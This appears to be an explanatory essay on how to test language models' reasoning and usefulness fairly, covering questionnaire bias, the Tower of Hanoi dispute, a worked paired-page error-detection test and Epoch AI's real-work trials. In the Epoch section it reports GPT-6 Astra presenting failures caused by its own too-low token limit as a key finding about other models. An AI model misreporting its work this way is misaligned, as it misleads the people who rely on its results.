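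But the text versions may have changed what the tasks measure. The digits stay in the prompt, so repeating them is closer to copying than to remembering. When repeating nine digits forwards, the models had an average accuracy of 0.750, compared with 0.327 for people. When repeating three digits backwards, they averaged 0.611, compared with 0.961 for people. The low correlation is therefore good evidence that these two tasks do not measure a shared working memory in the models, but not that the models lack one. The study also left out closed models such as Claude and GPT, and the overall difference in grouping between people and models was not statistically reliable.

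Two measures of a model's confidence can disagree. Hou and colleagues scored how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence scored 0.573, compared with 0.714 for people. But when the researchers used the probabilities that 41 of the models gave to the possible answers, the score was 0.763. In another task, where the models could bet one or two sweets on each answer, 37 of the 54 always bet the same number. One of these, Gemma 3 27B, always bet one sweet, though it was right 86.7 per cent of the time. Many models seemed to be favouring a label, so a tester could have learned little about their confidence from the bets.

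Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found a similar problem with personality questionnaires. These contain forward items, such as "I worry about things", and reverse items, such as "I keep my cool". If F is the average answer to the forward items, R the average answer to the reverse items and m the midpoint of the scale, then

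trait = m + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person who answers 5 to the first item and 1 to the second has a trait score of 5 and a bias of 0. A model that answers 4 to both has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of 1, because it agrees with both items even though they are opposites. The reverse items serve the same purpose as the lamp in the couch-and-lamp pair.

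Response bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between 56 models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between 20,993 people. The model percentages describe how models differ from one another, not how much of any one model's answers is bias. Five models gave the same number for every item. The ten closed models were less biased than the open ones, and on two of the five traits their typical bias matched people's.

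A questionnaire without enough reverse items can make such a bias look like a stable personality. According to *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), one component explains 47.1 per cent of the differences between 50 models on 45 questionnaires. It would be worth checking how much of that component is bias before calling it a trait.

Some results are more favourable. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Psychometrics* that four older models' answers to a questionnaire about Amazon's product recommendations generally met the usual validity criteria. But each model could see its earlier answers before giving the next one, which encourages consistency whatever the questions measure.

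*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from games in which players have to anticipate an opponent. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while a computer opponent chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In rock-paper-scissors with letters for move names, it adapted to increasingly sophisticated opponents and outperformed people.

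The researchers also fitted mathematical models of different strategies to the choices. These fits give more information about the process than payoffs do, because two strategies can earn the same amount through different sequences of choices. But a fitted strategy is still a description of behaviour, and that behaviour depended on the prompt. Requiring GPT-4.1 to predict the opponent's choice first raised its average payoff from 18.5, far below people's, to 27.8, about the same as people's. The 2,099 "agents" were repeated runs of a few models, so they provide little evidence about other models.

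### Output limits and impossible puzzles

A test can also demand something besides reasoning, and a model that fails for that reason can look as if it failed to reason. Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* included the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small towers, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles became harder still, the models also wrote less reasoning. The paper concluded that the models had not developed generalisable reasoning.

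Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models had too few tokens to write out their answers. Each move takes about ten tokens, and the main models were limited to about 64,000.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No model had room to list the moves for 15 disks, but the collapse began at sizes that fit easily. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stopped early even though they had room to continue. One model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran few trials, though, and the program is a textbook exercise that the models could have recalled.

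In a revised version, Apple's researchers dropped the towers with more than 12 disks and looked at where the mistakes occurred. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models could run out of space. Giving the models the algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

The collapse probably happened because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more mistakes per move as the tower grew, not only because larger towers take more moves. The model was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If that means 95 per cent correct, and the error rate per move stays the same in larger towers, it should solve eight disks, which take 255 moves, about 66 per cent of the time (0.95^(255/31) ≈ 0.66). A collapse at eight disks is a much steeper drop.

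*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Gemini still struggled from about eight disks. Apple's larger versions of the river-crossing puzzle had been impossible to solve. In a solvable version with a boat for four, Gemini could get 100 pairs across. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. The length of a solution therefore did not reliably predict how hard the puzzle was for Gemini.

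Both sides were partly right. Some of the failures came from the test, but these 2025 models were also unreliable at carrying out a long, exact procedure. The study had no human baseline for the puzzles, but many people would also lose their place somewhere in 255 moves, and few observers would conclude that those people cannot reason. Before drawing that conclusion about a model, a tester should check that the task is possible, that the answer fits in the space allowed, and that the model also fails when it can give the answer in another form.

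### Proofs and errands

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs establish that, as a grid of numbers grows, computing its permanent takes vastly more additions and multiplications than computing its similar-looking determinant. The proof checker Lean can verify versions of both proofs. Yet in July 2026, the models tested for *The Model Says Walk* often chose to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

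These were different systems. The July test included some fairly weak models, and several of the stronger ones rarely made such mistakes. After using Anthropic's newest model, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That is one experienced user's impression, and a paired test of the newest models would be better evidence.

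A mathematical problem also states its assumptions, whereas the question about tyres omits the fact that the car has to be at the shop. A lab can run proofs through a checker and discard the ones that fail, but someone who asks for advice usually gets one answer and no checker.

Even the best models have different strengths. On Epoch AI's indexes of benchmark scores, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167 (Jaeho Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

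A single yes-or-no verdict on "reasoning" is therefore misleading. A checked proof of an open problem is excellent evidence of reasoning in the behavioural sense, at least in mathematics, and so counts against the claim that models cannot reason. But saying that they can reason invites people to trust them with errands, because a person who could prove VP ≠ VNP would know to take the car to the tyre shop. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the human network predicts that these abilities go together, but in some models they do not. A more useful verdict specifies the task, the model, its settings and how often it goes wrong.

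### Forty pairs of client reports

Suppose a consultant wants to know whether a model can catch errors in reports before they go to clients. The consultant picks 40 corrected mistakes from the firm's old drafts, including wrong figures, faulty comparisons and conclusions that the data do not support. For each mistake, the consultant prepares two otherwise identical copies of the page, one with the mistake and one with the correction. A colleague who hasn't seen the drafts confirms that the correction is right and that the page contains enough information to find the mistake.

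Each of the 80 pages goes into a new chat, in random order, with the product, settings and prompt the staff would use. The two versions must never share a chat, since the model could find the mistake by comparing them. The prompt should ask the model to check the page without mentioning an error.

The consultant sets the scoring rule before collecting any answers. A reply counts as a flag if it says the passage where the two versions differ is wrong and explains why clearly enough for a colleague to investigate. A vague suggestion to double-check the figures does not count. The scorer knows where the versions differ but not which one is correct. The consultant separately counts complaints about the rest of the page, because staff will have to deal with those too.

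Suppose these are the results.

| Which version the model flagged | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the flawed one | 26 |
| Both | 12 |
| Neither | 1 |
| Only the corrected one | 1 |

The model flagged 38 of the 40 errors (95 per cent) and 13 of the 40 corrected passages (32.5 per cent), so its selectivity is 0.95 − 0.325 = 0.625. A test with only flawed pages would have produced only the first figure, and the firm might have bought the product because of it.

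The consultant calculates the interval by giving each pair a score of 1 if the model flagged only the flawed version, −1 if it flagged only the corrected one, and 0 otherwise. The 40 scores average 0.625, with a standard error of about 0.084, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.46 to 0.79. Halving the width of that interval would take about 160 pairs.

The errors clearly made a difference to the replies. If they had made none, a split at least as lopsided as 26 to 1 would happen by chance less than once in a million tests. But the false alarms could be a serious nuisance. If 5 per cent of the passages in new reports are wrong, and the model flags right and wrong passages at the same rates as in this test, only about one flag in eight will point to a real error. Passages that were right from the start may attract fewer false alarms than these corrected ones, so the firm should check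 a sample of them too.

The consultant could then write: "On pages from our past reports, this version of the model, with our usual prompt and settings, flagged 38 of 40 known errors. It also flagged 13 of the 40 passages after we had corrected them." These results justify using the model for a first read, with a person checking whatever it flags. They don't justify sending out a report just because the model flagged nothing, since the test included only errors the firm had already noticed. They also don't show that the model understands the reports or that its next version will do as well.

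The consultant should also read the odd results. In the pair where the model flagged only the corrected version, the firm's correction may be wrong. If the 12 pairs where it flagged both versions have something in common, such as rounded percentages that add up to 101, a line in the prompt might prevent many false alarms. The consultant would then need new pairs to test the new prompt, because the change was based on the old ones.

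Two or three colleagues should do the same test, each seeing only one version of every page. If they catch 70 per cent of the errors and object to 5 per cent of the corrected passages, their selectivity is 0.65, about the same as the model's. They would miss more errors than the model but waste much less time on false objections, so the firm might well want to use both.

### Testing on real work

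Checking a page for one error is a small part of a consultant's job. Epoch AI, a research group, gives models whole tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The October 2026 round used 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

In that round, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not mean the models are 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all the work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about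 those models' abilities, much the same mistake that Lawsen accused Apple's researchers of making.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six newer models in November and none met its standard for employees. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two are roughly level on Epoch's overall benchmark index, so a firm that chose between them on the index alone would have missed that difference.

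Tests like this come much closer to what an employer wants to know than 40 pairs of pages do, but they are slow to mark and cover few tasks from a single workplace. They also don't isolate the cause of a failure, since a poor research plan might come from weak reasoning, missing background or a misread instruction. The average also depends on which tasks stay in the set. Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the remaining tasks understate how much of the work models can do.

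The consultant can combine the two approaches by having the model and the usual reviewer check every new report separately for a month. Suppose the reviewer finds 20 real errors and the model finds 15, including 12 that the reviewer also found, so together they find 23. The model caught 12 of the reviewer's 20, or 60 per cent. If it caught the same share of all errors, its 15 are 60 per cent of a total of 25, so both missed about two, or more if they tend to miss the same subtle mistakes.
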